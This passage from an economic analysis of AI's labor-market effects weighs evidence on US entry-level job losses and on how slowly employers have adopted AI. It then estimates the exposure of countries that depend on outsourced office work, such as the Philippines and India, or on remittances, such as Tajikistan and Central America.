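The main rival explanation for the entry-level job losses is higher interest rates. The US central bank raised rates sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Axios popularized this explanation in *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates explain overall employment better than they explain the entry-level losses. In their payroll data, controlling for occupations' sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result, although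 their measure of that sensitivity predates 2020. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a 12.4% decline for 22-to-24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

Two other objections are harder to dismiss. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups fell from 18 percentage points to 9. AI may be hurting graduates' job prospects in particular, since it is good at what people learn from textbooks, or graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons. The firms in the payroll data also aren't typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in those data but 2 in a large national survey. The two sources agreed closely on professional, information and financial services, so the decline is probably real in white-collar industries, but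 the payroll data probably exaggerate it for the economy as a whole.

AI has probably caused part of the decline, but nobody has shown how much. The evidence is consistent with AI having reduced young people's jobs in exposed occupations by a few percent, or by several times that.

### Why unemployment can stay flat

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant increase in unemployment among new graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. One might expect such an increase if AI is closing off entry-level jobs. The result was the same after adding people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed.

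These results are compatible with a real loss of entry-level jobs. In the payroll data, 22-to-25-year-olds hold less than a tenth of all jobs, so an 11% fall in their employment in exposed occupations removes well under 1% of total employment. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of that decline, and the age group's total employment fell by only about 2%. Many young people who miss out on exposed jobs find other work, so they aren't unemployed even if they lose the career they wanted.

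Others never enter the statistics. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labor force, as students do when they graduate. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) puts more weight on unemployed people taking longer to find a job. Neither analysis attributes the decline to layoffs. But AI can't explain the whole slowdown in job finding, because less exposed workers account for about half of it since mid-2023, according to *Aggregate or Structural* (Borovičková and Macaluso 2026).

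The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, according to research described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

The unemployment rate is an even less reliable warning sign in poor countries. International statistics count anyone who did an hour's paid work in a week as employed, and few people in these countries can afford to go without work. A Kenyan graduate who sells phone credit because no office will hire her doesn't raise the unemployment rate.

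This limits what one can learn from Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, a policy paper from Ashoka University in India. They compared unemployment in 133 countries from 2010 to 2024 to see whether it changed differently in more exposed countries after 2018, when earlier kinds of AI spread, and after 2022, when chatbots did. Because firms' decisions to use AI may depend on the job market, they used an index of governments' readiness for AI to isolate AI's effect after 2022.

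After 2018, unemployment was 1.82 percentage points lower for each unit on the study's exposure scale, or about 0.6 points for a typical difference between countries (one standard deviation). But this is poor evidence that AI created jobs, because the more exposed countries were already following a different trend before 2018, as the researchers acknowledge. Rich countries have more office workers, but they also have many other advantages.

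After 2022, the estimated rise in unemployment was 0.87 points per unit of exposure (95% confidence interval −0.90 to +2.64). For a country with exposure one standard deviation higher, the change in unemployment could have been anywhere from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.9. The readiness index may also reflect good government in general, which affects unemployment regardless of AI. The study shows no catastrophe by 2024, but it could easily have missed a serious effect on young workers.

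### AI has improved faster than employers have adopted it

The best direct measure of how much paid remote work AI could take over is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It measures the share of real freelance projects that an AI agent completes at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest general-release model scored 41.3%, roughly double the score of two other recent models.

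A freelance project is easier to hand to an AI agent than a job is, because the instructions and files come in one package. An agent that fails on most projects can't simply replace a freelancer, but a client who can quickly tell good work from bad could try the AI first and hire a person only when it fails. If the AI succeeded on 41% of the projects tried this way, freelancers would lose those projects.

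Adoption has moved much more slowly. Nearly half of American workers use AI, but mostly for a small part of the day. Meng and Chen (2026) report in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* that surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026 put its use at 4.1–6.3% of working hours. In the World Bank's survey, firms in poorer countries were less than half as likely as American firms to use AI agents or automated workflows.

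Low use of AI makes it hard to interpret studies that find no job losses. American workers say AI saves them 1.4–2.2% of their hours. If employers had turned every saved hour into a job cut, total employment would be about 2% lower, with larger losses in exposed occupations. Meng and Chen re-estimated two studies that found no clear effect and concluded that neither could rule out losses of this size.

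Denmark provides more precise evidence. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys on chatbot use to official employment records and found that most employers in exposed occupations had started chatbot initiatives. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours, and employers had reorganized tasks instead. This is good evidence that a country can adopt chatbots widely without losing much work, but the study period ended in late 2024, before agents could complete many projects by themselves.

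### Gradual adjustment or a sudden break

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the economist Guy Berger expects AI to change employment over years and probably decades. Berger predicts a long series of transitions in particular roles, some of them fast, but no lasting mass unemployment.

Recent American data mostly support this view. Job openings rose in October 2026 in finance and professional services, two fields vulnerable to AI, according to *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026). *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that companies have attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI since May 2023. That averages about 5,000 a month, out of roughly 1.6 million US layoffs a month. Companies' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, but the true number could be ten times higher and still be hard to see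 in the total.

Even if AI causes few job losses while the economy is growing, it may cause more in a recession. Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace up to 9% of American workers, and the bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that firms have usually automated during downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs fell in each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never fully recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

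In June, Briggs estimated that AI would displace about 15 million workers over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, or 8% more than current layoffs. If half of the displacement came during a two-year recession, it would be more than 300,000 a month, on top of the layoffs caused by the recession itself. Goldman doesn't forecast a recession in 2027, but few forecasters predict recessions in advance.

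AI could also displace workers more suddenly than earlier machines did. A factory had to buy and install its robots, whereas thousands of firms that already use an AI system can get a better version on the same day. Employers also use AI for much less than it can do, so they could automate a great deal without waiting for further progress. Long quiet periods interrupted by rapid losses in particular occupations, especially during recessions, therefore seem more likely than a decade of smooth adjustment.

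Outsourced services may see some of the fastest losses, because a few foreign clients make the decisions. A phone company with 3,000 agents in Manila might keep all of them until its contract expires, then renew for 500. The renewal could be the first public sign of trouble.

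## Countries that sell office work to foreign clients

If an American company renewed its outsourcing contract with 2,500 fewer agents, the job losses would hurt one part of Manila. They would become a national problem if many other American companies made similar cuts within a year or two, which is more likely in outsourced services than in most industries.

### Why the losses could come together

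Foreign clients decide whether to replace outsourced workers with AI. They are fewer than the thousands of employers who make that decision separately across a country's own economy, and they often face the same pressures at the same time. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study, reports that nearly three-quarters of the clients of Philippine contact centers are in the United States. Most of the contact center companies are also foreign-owned. Concentrix and Accenture together employ about a tenth of the industry's workforce.

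Suppose 20 clients each buy a twentieth of a country's outsourced services, and each has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least six leave, taking 30% of the work with them, is about 1%. If they all respond in the same way to one event, such as an American recession, a better AI system, or a US law against offshore call centers, there is a 10% chance that all 20 leave. The expected loss is 10% of the work in both cases, but losing at least 30% is much more likely in the second.

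A single client's decision can also affect workers in several cities. Dozens of former employees of TTEC, an American outsourcing company, complained to the Philippine labor department that they lost their jobs because the phone company Verizon had ended its contract. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that TTEC allegedly put at least 1,500 agents on floating status at sites in Metro Manila, Cebu and Iloilo. As reported, the complaint was not about AI, but an AI system that took over the same calls would have the same effect.

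Philippine employers can put workers on floating status for up to six months. These workers still formally have jobs, so official figures might not show the first six months of a collapse. Companies also rarely announce layoffs, because announcements attract regulators.

When a foreign client replaces workers with AI, the country that loses the jobs doesn't get the savings. If an American phone company replaces its Manila agents, the money it saves stays in the United States. The savings would stay in the Philippines if a Manila bank replaced a clerk, and the bank could invest them, pay tax on them or lower its fees.

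Some clients may keep the contract but demand a much lower price because AI does most of the work. The outsourcing company then survives with fewer employees, and part of its revenue may still leave the country. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that foreign-owned health care firms in the Philippines often have their IT departments in other countries, such as India, so automating the work could move income as well as jobs abroad.

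### How much each country depends on this work

Two ratios give a rough idea of what a country has at stake:

job dependence = sector jobs / total employment

export dependence = sector exports / gross domestic product (GDP)

In the Philippines, this work provides 1.9 million of about 50 million jobs. That is a job dependence of 3.8%, which indicates how many households could lose a wage. The work brings in $40 billion in an economy of about $490 billion, an export dependence of about 8%. Export dependence indicates how much foreign income the country could lose, which matters for its currency and its government's budget.

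| Country | Sector jobs | Job dependence | Sector exports per year | Export dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 1.9 million | 3.8% | $40 billion | 8% |
| India | 5.95 million | 1% | $246 billion | 6% |
| Jamaica | 50,000–60,000 | About 4% | Somewhat under $1 billion | About 4% |
| Pakistan | Several hundred thousand | Under 1% | About $4 billion | About 1% |
| South Africa | About 100,000 | Under 1% | A few billion dollars at most | Under 1% |
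| Kenya | Tens of thousands | Well under 1% | Under $1 billion | Under 1% |

The figures for the last four countries are accurate enough to separate Jamaica from Kenya, but too rough to rank Kenya against South Africa.

The Philippine figures come from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), and the Indian ones from Nasscom, India's technology industry lobby. Both associations want to attract clients and investors and keep their governments' support, so they have reason to make the industry look large. IBPAP also reports revenue, which isn't quite the same as exports. Bjurman Bergman and Wang put Philippine exports of digitally delivered services at $29.4 billion in 2023, or about 7% of GDP. India's 5.95 million workers include people who build software for Indian customers and engineers whose work has little in common with a call center's, so less than 1% of the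 country's jobs actually depend on outsourced office work.

If sales of office work to foreign clients collapsed, India would lose a lot of foreign income, but few of its households would directly lose a wage. In the Philippines, the loss of foreign income would also be large, and many households would lose a wage. A single 1,000-seat call center in Jamaica accounts for about the same share of national employment as 36,000 jobs would in the Philippines.

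### If the Philippines lost 30% of the industry

Suppose the Philippines lost 30% of its outsourced services in two years. Nobody forecasts this, but the example shows where the damage from such a shock would fall. It uses 2025 figures, an average wage of 35,000 pesos a month (about $570) and two dependents per worker. The wage is an assumption from the lower part of the 15,000 to 120,000 peso range that Rogelberg reports for call-center workers.

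| Loss | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 30% of 1.9 million | 570,000 |
| Export revenue | 30% of $40 billion | $12 billion a year |
| People who lose their main income | 570,000 workers and two dependents each | 1.7 million |
| Wages | 570,000 × 420,000 pesos a year | 239 billion pesos ($3.9 billion) |
| Income tax | 570,000 × about 26,500 pesos | 15 billion pesos |
| Value-added tax | 12% tax on about 60% of lost take-home pay | 14 billion pesos |

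The 570,000 jobs are 1.1% of Philippine employment. If none of these workers found other work, national unemployment would rise from about 5% to about 6%, still well below its 2021 level.

Metro Manila would be hit much harder. If two-thirds of the losses fell there, it would lose about 380,000 jobs, or roughly one in fifteen. Many of the workers are young, and most work near one another. The landlords, drivers and food stalls that depend on the same office towers would lose their customers at the same time.

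High staff turnover would protect workers less than one might expect. Philippine contact centers recruit hundreds of thousands of people a year, so in theory they could shrink by 285,000 jobs a year largely by not replacing people who quit. But agents who quit one call center often join another, and in a shrinking industry they would not find another opening. Contracts also end site by site, so a company can't offset the closure of an office in Iloilo with resignations in Manila.

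Part of the $12 billion already leaves the Philippines as profits and payments for equipment and software. If two-thirds stays, the country would lose $8 billion a year, or 1.6% of GDP, in wages, rent and payments to local suppliers. People who lost that income would then spend less at other businesses. If each lost dollar reduced other people's income by another 50 cents, the total loss would reach $12 billion, or 2.4% of GDP. A loss of that size over two years would probably cause a recession in Manila and slower growth in the rest of the country.

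The peso would weaken because foreign clients would buy fewer pesos to pay Filipino workers. The central bank held around $110 billion in foreign reserves at the end of 2025, enough to cover a gap of $8 billion a year for some time. This loss alone therefore probably wouldn't cause a currency crisis, but it could contribute to one if oil prices rose or another source of foreign income fell at the same time.

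A weaker peso makes imported fuel and food more expensive for everyone. It also makes Filipino agents cheaper for foreign clients, but that would save few jobs. A 10% fall in the peso would cut the price of an agent by at most 10%, while in the earlier phone company example, running and checking the AI cost only a quarter of the outsourcer's price.

The direct loss of income tax and value-added tax would be about 29 billion pesos, less than 1% of the national government's revenue. The loss is small because the first 250,000 pesos of a worker's annual income is tax-free and many outsourcing companies operate in special zones with tax incentives. The state pension and social insurance fund would lose more, about 36 billion pesos a year, because contributions are 15% of wages. Tax losses from suppliers and shops would add to these amounts. However, suddenly having to help 1.7 million people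 would be a bigger problem for the government than the lost revenue.

### Why the industry is still growing

So far, nothing like this has happened. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI is helping the industry grow. Slok calls this an example of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. If AI makes a customer call cheaper, companies may offer phone support to more customers and in more markets. Slok cites rising headcount and falling unemployment, which went from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India between 2021 and July 2026.

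The unemployment figures are weak evidence. Slok writes that outsourcing "accounts for a large share of employment" in the two countries, but its share is about 4% in the Philippines and 1% in the other country. If Philippine outsourcers had cut a tenth of their staff, national unemployment would have risen by less than 0.4 percentage points. Other events have changed the unemployment rate much more. In 2021 the country was still recovering from the pandemic. In November 2025 unemployment was 4.4%, up from 3.2% a year earlier. Guinigundo and Manalac point to slow growth, severe weather and delays in public construction in *Growth slowdown exposes labor market vulnerabilities* (2026).

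Headcount is better evidence, though most of the published numbers have the same source. Slok and The Straits Times both took their employment figures from IBPAP. The count of 1.68 million contact center workers in *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (Quiambao, 2026) comes from the contact centers' own association, the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, and is about 60,000 higher than a year earlier. Companies' expansion plans support the claim of growth. For example, Concentrix has announced a site in Quezon City with 4,000 jobs, and Omega Healthcare has talked of doubling its Philippine staff to 5,000.

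In July 2026, IBPAP cut its forecast for the industry's employment in 2028 to between 1.85 and 2.14 million people, down from the 2.5 million it expected in 2022. JC Punongbayan, writing in The Straits Times, sees the cut partly as a correction of an unrealistic target, since reaching 2.5 million would have required job growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025.

### When growth in demand stops protecting jobs

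The dispute is easier to follow with a simple rule. Let Q be the amount of work that clients order, q the amount one worker completes in a year, and N the number of workers. Then N = Q / q, and for small changes:

growth in N ≈ growth in Q − growth in q

Employment growth roughly equals demand growth minus productivity growth, so jobs disappear when productivity grows faster than demand. Slok emphasizes demand, while people who expect AI to destroy the industry emphasize productivity.

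The associations publish neither quantity, but they do publish revenue, which is the amount of work multiplied by its price. Dividing revenue by headcount gives revenue per worker, and its growth combines changes in productivity and price.

| Industry and period | Revenue growth per year | Job growth per year | Growth in revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 2023 | 9.2% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
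| Philippines, 2025 | 5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| Philippines, 2026 (forecast) | 5.3% | 3.6% | 1.6% |
| Philippines, 2025–2028, faster scenario | 7.8% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| Philippines, 2025–2028, slower scenario | 2.4% | −0.7% | 3.2% |
| India, fiscal year 2026 | 6.1% | 2.3% | 3.7% |

Weaker revenue growth accounts for nearly all of the slowdown in Philippine job growth. Between 2023 and 2025, job growth fell by 4.5 percentage points and revenue growth fell by 4.2. Ammachchi describes the slowdown as a widening gap between revenue and jobs, but the gap widened by only 0.3 points, and it narrowed if job growth in 2025 was 4.4%, an earlier estimate that Ammachchi also gives. The forecast for 2026 is similar to the industry's roadmap, in which IBPAP aimed for 1.97 million jobs and $42 billion in exports that year (Ayeng, 2026, *IBPAP finalizing 2026 growth forecast*).

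AI could still be behind the weaker revenue. Some clients may now answer simple questions with a chatbot instead of sending them to Manila. Falling prices can also hide rising productivity. Clients of Philippine IT services firms seek price cuts of about 5% a year. If the whole industry had cut its prices by 5% in 2025, revenue growth of 5% would mean that it did about 10% more work and each worker completed almost 7% more. Cheaper service would then be bringing in more work, as Slok argues, while AI was quickly making workers more productive, as the pessimists argue. The revenue and headcount figures are consistent with this.

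IBPAP's scenarios for 2028 suggest that the industry would lose jobs if revenue grew by less than about 3% a year. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) reports that revenue reaches $50.5 billion and employment 2.14 million in the faster scenario. In the slower one, revenue reaches $43.3 billion but employment falls to 1.85 million, from 1.89 million in 2025. In both, revenue per worker grows by a little over 3% a year, about twice the recent rate, so employment falls unless revenue grows at least as fast. Revenue grew by 5% in 2025, only about two percentage points above that threshold.

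Faster automation would raise that threshold. Some contact center firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that AI could take over up to half of simple tasks and calls within three years. If simple calls take up 40% of agents' time and AI handles half of them, 80 agents can do the work of 100, so output per worker rises by 25% in three years, or 7.7% a year. If demand grows by 5% a year, employment falls by about 2.5% a year. The industry would lose roughly 140,000 jobs in three years, a serious loss, though mostly through reduced hiring.

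Losing 30% of jobs in two years would take a much bigger change. If clients ordered as much work as before, output per worker would have to rise by 43%, or almost 20% a year. If clients also took back 15% of the work and used their own AI systems to do it, output per worker would have to rise by only about 10% a year. The Philippine industry has probably never seen productivity growth of 20% a year. But AI agents improved so much in 2026 that earlier productivity growth is a poor guide to the next two years.

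Investors seem more worried than the associations. Bjurman Bergman and Wang found that the share prices of companies that rely heavily on contact centers, such as Concentrix and Teleperformance, fell around the release of ChatGPT and had not recovered by 2025. In February 2026, a selloff of Indian IT companies cut their market value by about $44 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a company that has to charge clients less can lose its profits while keeping most of its staff.

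### What Philippine employers say about AI

IBPAP carried out the most widely quoted survey of Philippine outsourcing firms, which appears in the World Bank's case study. In the survey, 8% of firms reported job losses from AI and 13% reported job gains. Another 24% reported changes in the roles they needed, 26% a significant need for retraining, and 29% no change in the structure of their workforce.

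These results are less reassuring than they look. They count firms rather than workers, so a company with 100,000 employees may carry the same weight as one with 50. The five answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each firm could choose only one, so a firm that cut some jobs and redesigned others might have reported only the redesign. The survey also covers 2024–25, before AI agents could complete many tasks without help.

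The World Bank's own evidence comes from interviews with 40 firms, 20 workers and 15 officials and others in the Philippines and Uzbekistan. IBPAP helped arrange the Philippine data collection, so the sample may lean toward firms on good terms with the association. Even so, several managers spoke openly about cuts, and some worried that the industry was in denial.

Contact centers often sort agents into three levels. Level 1 agents handle basic requests, level 2 agents know a particular service such as hotel bookings, and level 3 agents deal with sensitive matters such as fraud. AI already does level 1 work such as resetting passwords and updating profiles, and companies planned to cut up to 10% of level 1 jobs in 2025. AI also writes the summaries that agents used to type after each call, which saves 30 to 60 seconds each time and makes agents about 10% more efficient.

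Medical coding, in which workers translate doctors' notes into codes for insurance claims, may change faster. The firms say people have to check most of the AI's output at first, but only about 5% of tasks after six months. Some firms expected to cut 15% of their staff in 2025 unless they found new clients. AI still makes mistakes that a human coder would not. At one firm, it failed to record procedures as critical care, which reduced what the insurer paid.

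Managers have an interest in how they describe AI's effects, because they want clients to believe it is making their service cheaper, workers to believe their jobs are safe, and the government to pay for training. A manager who predicts cuts of 10% may be preparing staff for them or asking for a subsidy. Total contact center employment grew in 2025, so either companies made fewer cuts than planned or growth elsewhere in the industry outweighed them.

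Clients are the biggest obstacle to faster adoption of AI. Many have old software and poor records, and some don't want to pay for automation before they know it will work. These problems protect workers in Manila for now, but the workers and their government have no control over how quickly American companies solve them.

### Fewer ways into the industry

People looking for their first office job may already be finding it harder to get one. Online job advertisements for Philippine contact center clerks and IT workers fell by more than half between late 2022 and 2024, while advertisements for shop assistants increased. Bjurman Bergman and Wang took these figures from Lightcast, which sells labor market data. Headcount rose throughout this period, so advertisements can't be a good measure of employment. Late 2022 came at the end of a hiring boom, and companies may since have found more recruits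 through referrals or lost fewer workers.

Official labor surveys show something similar, although they cover the whole economy. The ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026) finds that employment of 15-to-24-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell markedly between 2022 and 2024 in the Philippines and Thailand but kept growing in Vietnam. The ILO doesn't attribute the decline to AI, and because it answers to governments, employers and unions, it has less reason than an industry association to favor one side. Youth unemployment in the Philippines stayed at 6.9% from 2022 to 2023, and the share of young people neither working nor studying fell slightly.

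The ILO estimates that 28.1% of Philippine employment has more than minimal exposure to generative AI, the second-highest share among the nine Southeast Asian countries with data, after Singapore. This is several times the share of workers in outsourced services, so most exposed Filipinos work for local employers, who have less reason to automate at local wages. An IMF working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (2025), used a different measure and found that about a third of workers are highly exposed. AI is more likely to help than replace about 60% of these workers, which leaves about 13% of all workers at greater risk. Outsourced services have the highest proportion of jobs at risk of displacement.

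Getting a contact center job was difficult even before AI, and only about 15% of applicants succeed. As AI takes over simple calls, the remaining jobs require better English and more problem-solving, so that share could fall. Companies could then be short of qualified workers even as young people struggle to get hired.

### India's large firms are hiring less

Revenue is also growing faster than employment in India's industry. In *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), the industry lobby Nasscom expected revenue to grow by 6.1% to $315 billion in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook* reports that Nasscom expected the workforce to grow by 2.3%, or 135,000 people. These forecasts imply that revenue per worker grew by about 3.7%, much faster than in the Philippines. This may be because India sells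 more software and engineering, where AI tools save more time, but its companies may also have moved toward more expensive work.

University recruitment has fallen most. Nasscom's president, Rajesh Nambiar, said it "has come down significantly" and linked the decline to the widening gap between revenue and headcount, according to Business Standard. His admission is fairly convincing because Nasscom has a strong incentive to present the industry as a generous employer. India's engineering colleges still produce graduates who expected these jobs.

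The clearest job cuts have been at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company. Its workforce fell 3.2% between June and September 2025, from 613,069 to 593,314, according to company data in The Tribune's *TCS workforce count dips by 20,000 in 2nd quarter*. TCS had planned to lay off about 12,200 people over the whole fiscal year.

TCS and a union disagree about why so many people left. The company's head of human resources, Sudeep Kunnumal, said the decline included voluntary departures. He also said TCS had released about 1% of its staff, mainly mid-level and senior employees for whom it had no suitable role, according to Storyboard18's *TCS to ‘release with care’ mid-level staff*. That would mean about 6,000 people were released and nearly 14,000 quit and weren't replaced. The union NITES alleges that managers forced people to resign, and argues that a fall in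 the company's attrition rate shows the exits weren't voluntary, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Cut Nearly 20,000 Jobs in Q2, Union Alleges Forced Resignations*. Neither side is neutral, because TCS wants to avoid the cost and publicity of mass layoffs and the union wants members. As a listed company, TCS has good reason to report its headcount accurately, but it has more freedom in how it explains the change.

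Even TCS's decline doesn't show how much work AI has replaced, because demand from its clients was weak and the company said it was reorganizing around new kinds of work. If Nasscom's total is right, the rest of the industry added more than 135,000 jobs. But the cuts at TCS fell on experienced staff, unlike the American decline among young workers. Indian software engineers may now find it harder both to get a first job and to keep a well-paid one at 45, when they are likely to be supporting children and parents.

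### Countries that want more of this work

Kenya, Pakistan and South Africa have fewer outsourcing jobs to lose, and AI could help them compete for existing contracts. One advantage of the Philippines is that American customers find its agents' accents easy to understand. Software can now change an agent's accent during a call, so a company in Nairobi or Karachi could offer a similar service, perhaps at a lower wage. Bjurman Bergman and Wang warn that such tools could push down wages in Philippine call centers, although they could also let companies recruit in smaller Philippine cities.

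A new outsourcing hub usually starts with simple work, because clients won't trust an unfamiliar company with fraud cases or hospital bills. AI takes over simple work first. Suppose Kenya hoped to create 100,000 outsourcing jobs in five years, 70,000 of them in simple (level 1) work, and AI took over half of the level 1 work before anyone was hired. Kenya would end up with 65,000 new jobs. Both dependence ratios would rise, even though young Kenyans would have missed out on 35,000 office jobs because of the "white-collar bypass" that Gmyrek and colleagues worry about.

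## Countries that depend on money sent home by workers abroad

Even a country where few people do office work can lose foreign income because of AI. If a Tajik warehouse worker in Moscow loses his job to AI, his parents in Tajikistan have less money for food, but the country's unemployment rate doesn't change unless he comes back and looks for work.

### How the remittance-accounted score works

Murugan and colleagues adjust a country's exposure by looking at where its remittances come from. They describe the adjustment in words and print no formula for it, but this one fits their result for Tajikistan:

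r = Σ(s·n)

Here r is the remittance-accounted exposure, s is each sending country's share of the remittances, and n is that country's direct exposure.

Tajikistan's published exposure through remittances is 0.300, compared with a direct exposure of 0.222. Russia has an exposure score of 0.298 and accounts for 79% of Tajikistan's remittances, so it contributes 0.235 to the total. The other 21% comes from Germany (0.333) and several other countries. If their scores average about 0.31, they contribute the remaining 0.065.

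If this reading is right, the adjusted score doesn't depend on how much money migrants send. A country that received 1% of its GDP from the same places would also score 0.300. A combined score that gives each source of income its proper weight would be more useful:

combined exposure = (1 − g)·d + g·r

Tajikistan received $6.8 billion in remittances in 2024, equal to 47.9% of its GDP. Weighting the sending countries' exposure (0.300) by that share and Tajikistan's direct exposure (0.222) by the remaining 52.1% gives a combined exposure of 0.259. This is close to the Philippines' direct score and well below Russia's. Tajikistan's published score of 0.300 can't come from the same calculation, because the sending countries would have to average 0.385, which is higher than even Luxembourg's score.

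| Country | Direct exposure | Remittances (share of GDP) | Exposure of sending countries | Combined exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan | 0.222 | 47.9% | 0.300 | 0.26 |
| Honduras | 0.231 | About 25% | About 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Guatemala | 0.234 | About 25% | About 0.32 | 0.26 |
| El Salvador | 0.251 | About 25% | About 0.32 | 0.27 |

More than 80% of remittances to the three Central American countries come from the United States, so the table uses the US score for all three.

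Murugan and colleagues' adjustment raises the scores of 18 of the 19 countries with remittances above 10% of GDP. This is not very surprising, because people usually migrate to richer countries, which have higher scores.

The data on who sends the money are also weak. The World Bank estimates each sending country's share mainly from where migrants live. Its latest estimates are for 2021 and put Tajikistan's remittances at $2.9 billion. Some of the increase since then may not be wages. Transfers from Russia to neighboring countries jumped in 2022, when hundreds of thousands of Russians fled conscription or left in protest at the war. By May 2023, transfers to Kazakhstan, Georgia, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan were 33% lower than a year earlier, according to The Moscow Times' *Money Transfers From Russia Fall in Wartime First* (2023). If Tajikistan also received money from Russians who left, the 47.9%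 figure overstates its dependence on migrants' pay.

### Migrants don't do the average job

The bigger problem is that the adjustment assigns a Tajik laborer in Moscow the exposure of the average job in Russia, a country with many accountants and clerks. The whole adjustment disappears if Tajik migrants' jobs are just 26% less exposed than the sending countries' average (0.222 instead of 0.300). For Hondurans in the United States, the figure is 28%.

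A gap of that size is quite possible. If 60% of a group of migrants did manual work (scored at 0.15), 25% had driving, service or sales jobs (0.25), and 15% worked in offices (0.45), their average score would be 0.22, the same as Tajikistan's. These scores are invented, but the mix of jobs is plausible.

Immigrants in the United States are less likely than workers overall to hold the jobs most exposed to AI. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 31% of foreign-born workers were in the least exposed jobs and 15% in the most exposed, compared with 23% and 19% of all American workers. Immigrants held about a quarter of jobs in food preparation, factory production, health care support and transport in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute (2025). They also made up 26.3% of the construction workforce and about a third of tradespeople such as plumbers and electricians, according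 to Construction Dive. Brookings' *The AI durability of built environment careers* finds that many construction jobs are relatively safe from AI.

These averages include Indian software engineers, so they probably still overstate the exposure of Central Americans. Pew found that Asian workers, unlike most groups, were more likely to hold the most exposed jobs than the least exposed ones.

The Migration Policy Institute's *Navigating the Future of Work* seems to contradict this, but it measures jobs in decline, which aren't necessarily the jobs exposed to AI, and it doesn't separate immigrants from their children. In 2018, 26% of workers of immigrant origin held jobs in decline, compared with 29% of workers whose families had been in the country longer. "Immigrant origin" includes the American-born children of immigrants, who are more likely to work in offices and less likely to support a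 household abroad.

Tajiks in Russia work largely in construction, transport, trade and services, so the adjusted score probably overstates the direct threat to them as well. However, AI could still reduce their earnings in other ways:

- Office workers who lose their jobs order fewer renovations and restaurant meals, so the migrants who do this work lose income too.
- Displaced office workers may compete for migrants' jobs and push down wages.
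- Robots and self-driving vehicles may take over physical work. Garg and colleagues warn that looking only at AI misses much of the automation that is feasible in lower-income economies, and the same is probably true of migrants' manual jobs.
- Voters in the host country may demand that migrants leave.

Some evidence suggests that US-born workers wouldn't compete strongly for migrants' jobs. The economists Chloe East and Elizabeth Cox compared American immigration arrests with employment data from October 2023 through October 2025. The number of likely undocumented workers in farming, construction and manufacturing fell by 4%, but US-born workers didn't take their places, according to The Washington Times (2026). Bloomberg Law's *US Immigration Crackdown Hurts Some American Workers, Study Says* (2026) reported that employers didn't raise wages to attract them either. Office workers who lose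 their jobs to AI, such as insurance clerks, may be no more willing to do this work. The same study shows that migrants are already losing work because of deportation, so deportation is a more immediate threat to Honduras than AI.

### What happened when remittances fell before

Tajikistan's experience in 2015 gives some idea of what a large fall in remittances would do, though AI has not yet caused one in any country. Remittances equaled 42% of Tajikistan's GDP, and 90% of them came from Russia, according to UNIAN's *Tajikistan tops remittance-dependency ranking*. About half of working-age men worked abroad. Then oil prices fell, Western countries imposed sanctions on Russia, and the ruble collapsed.

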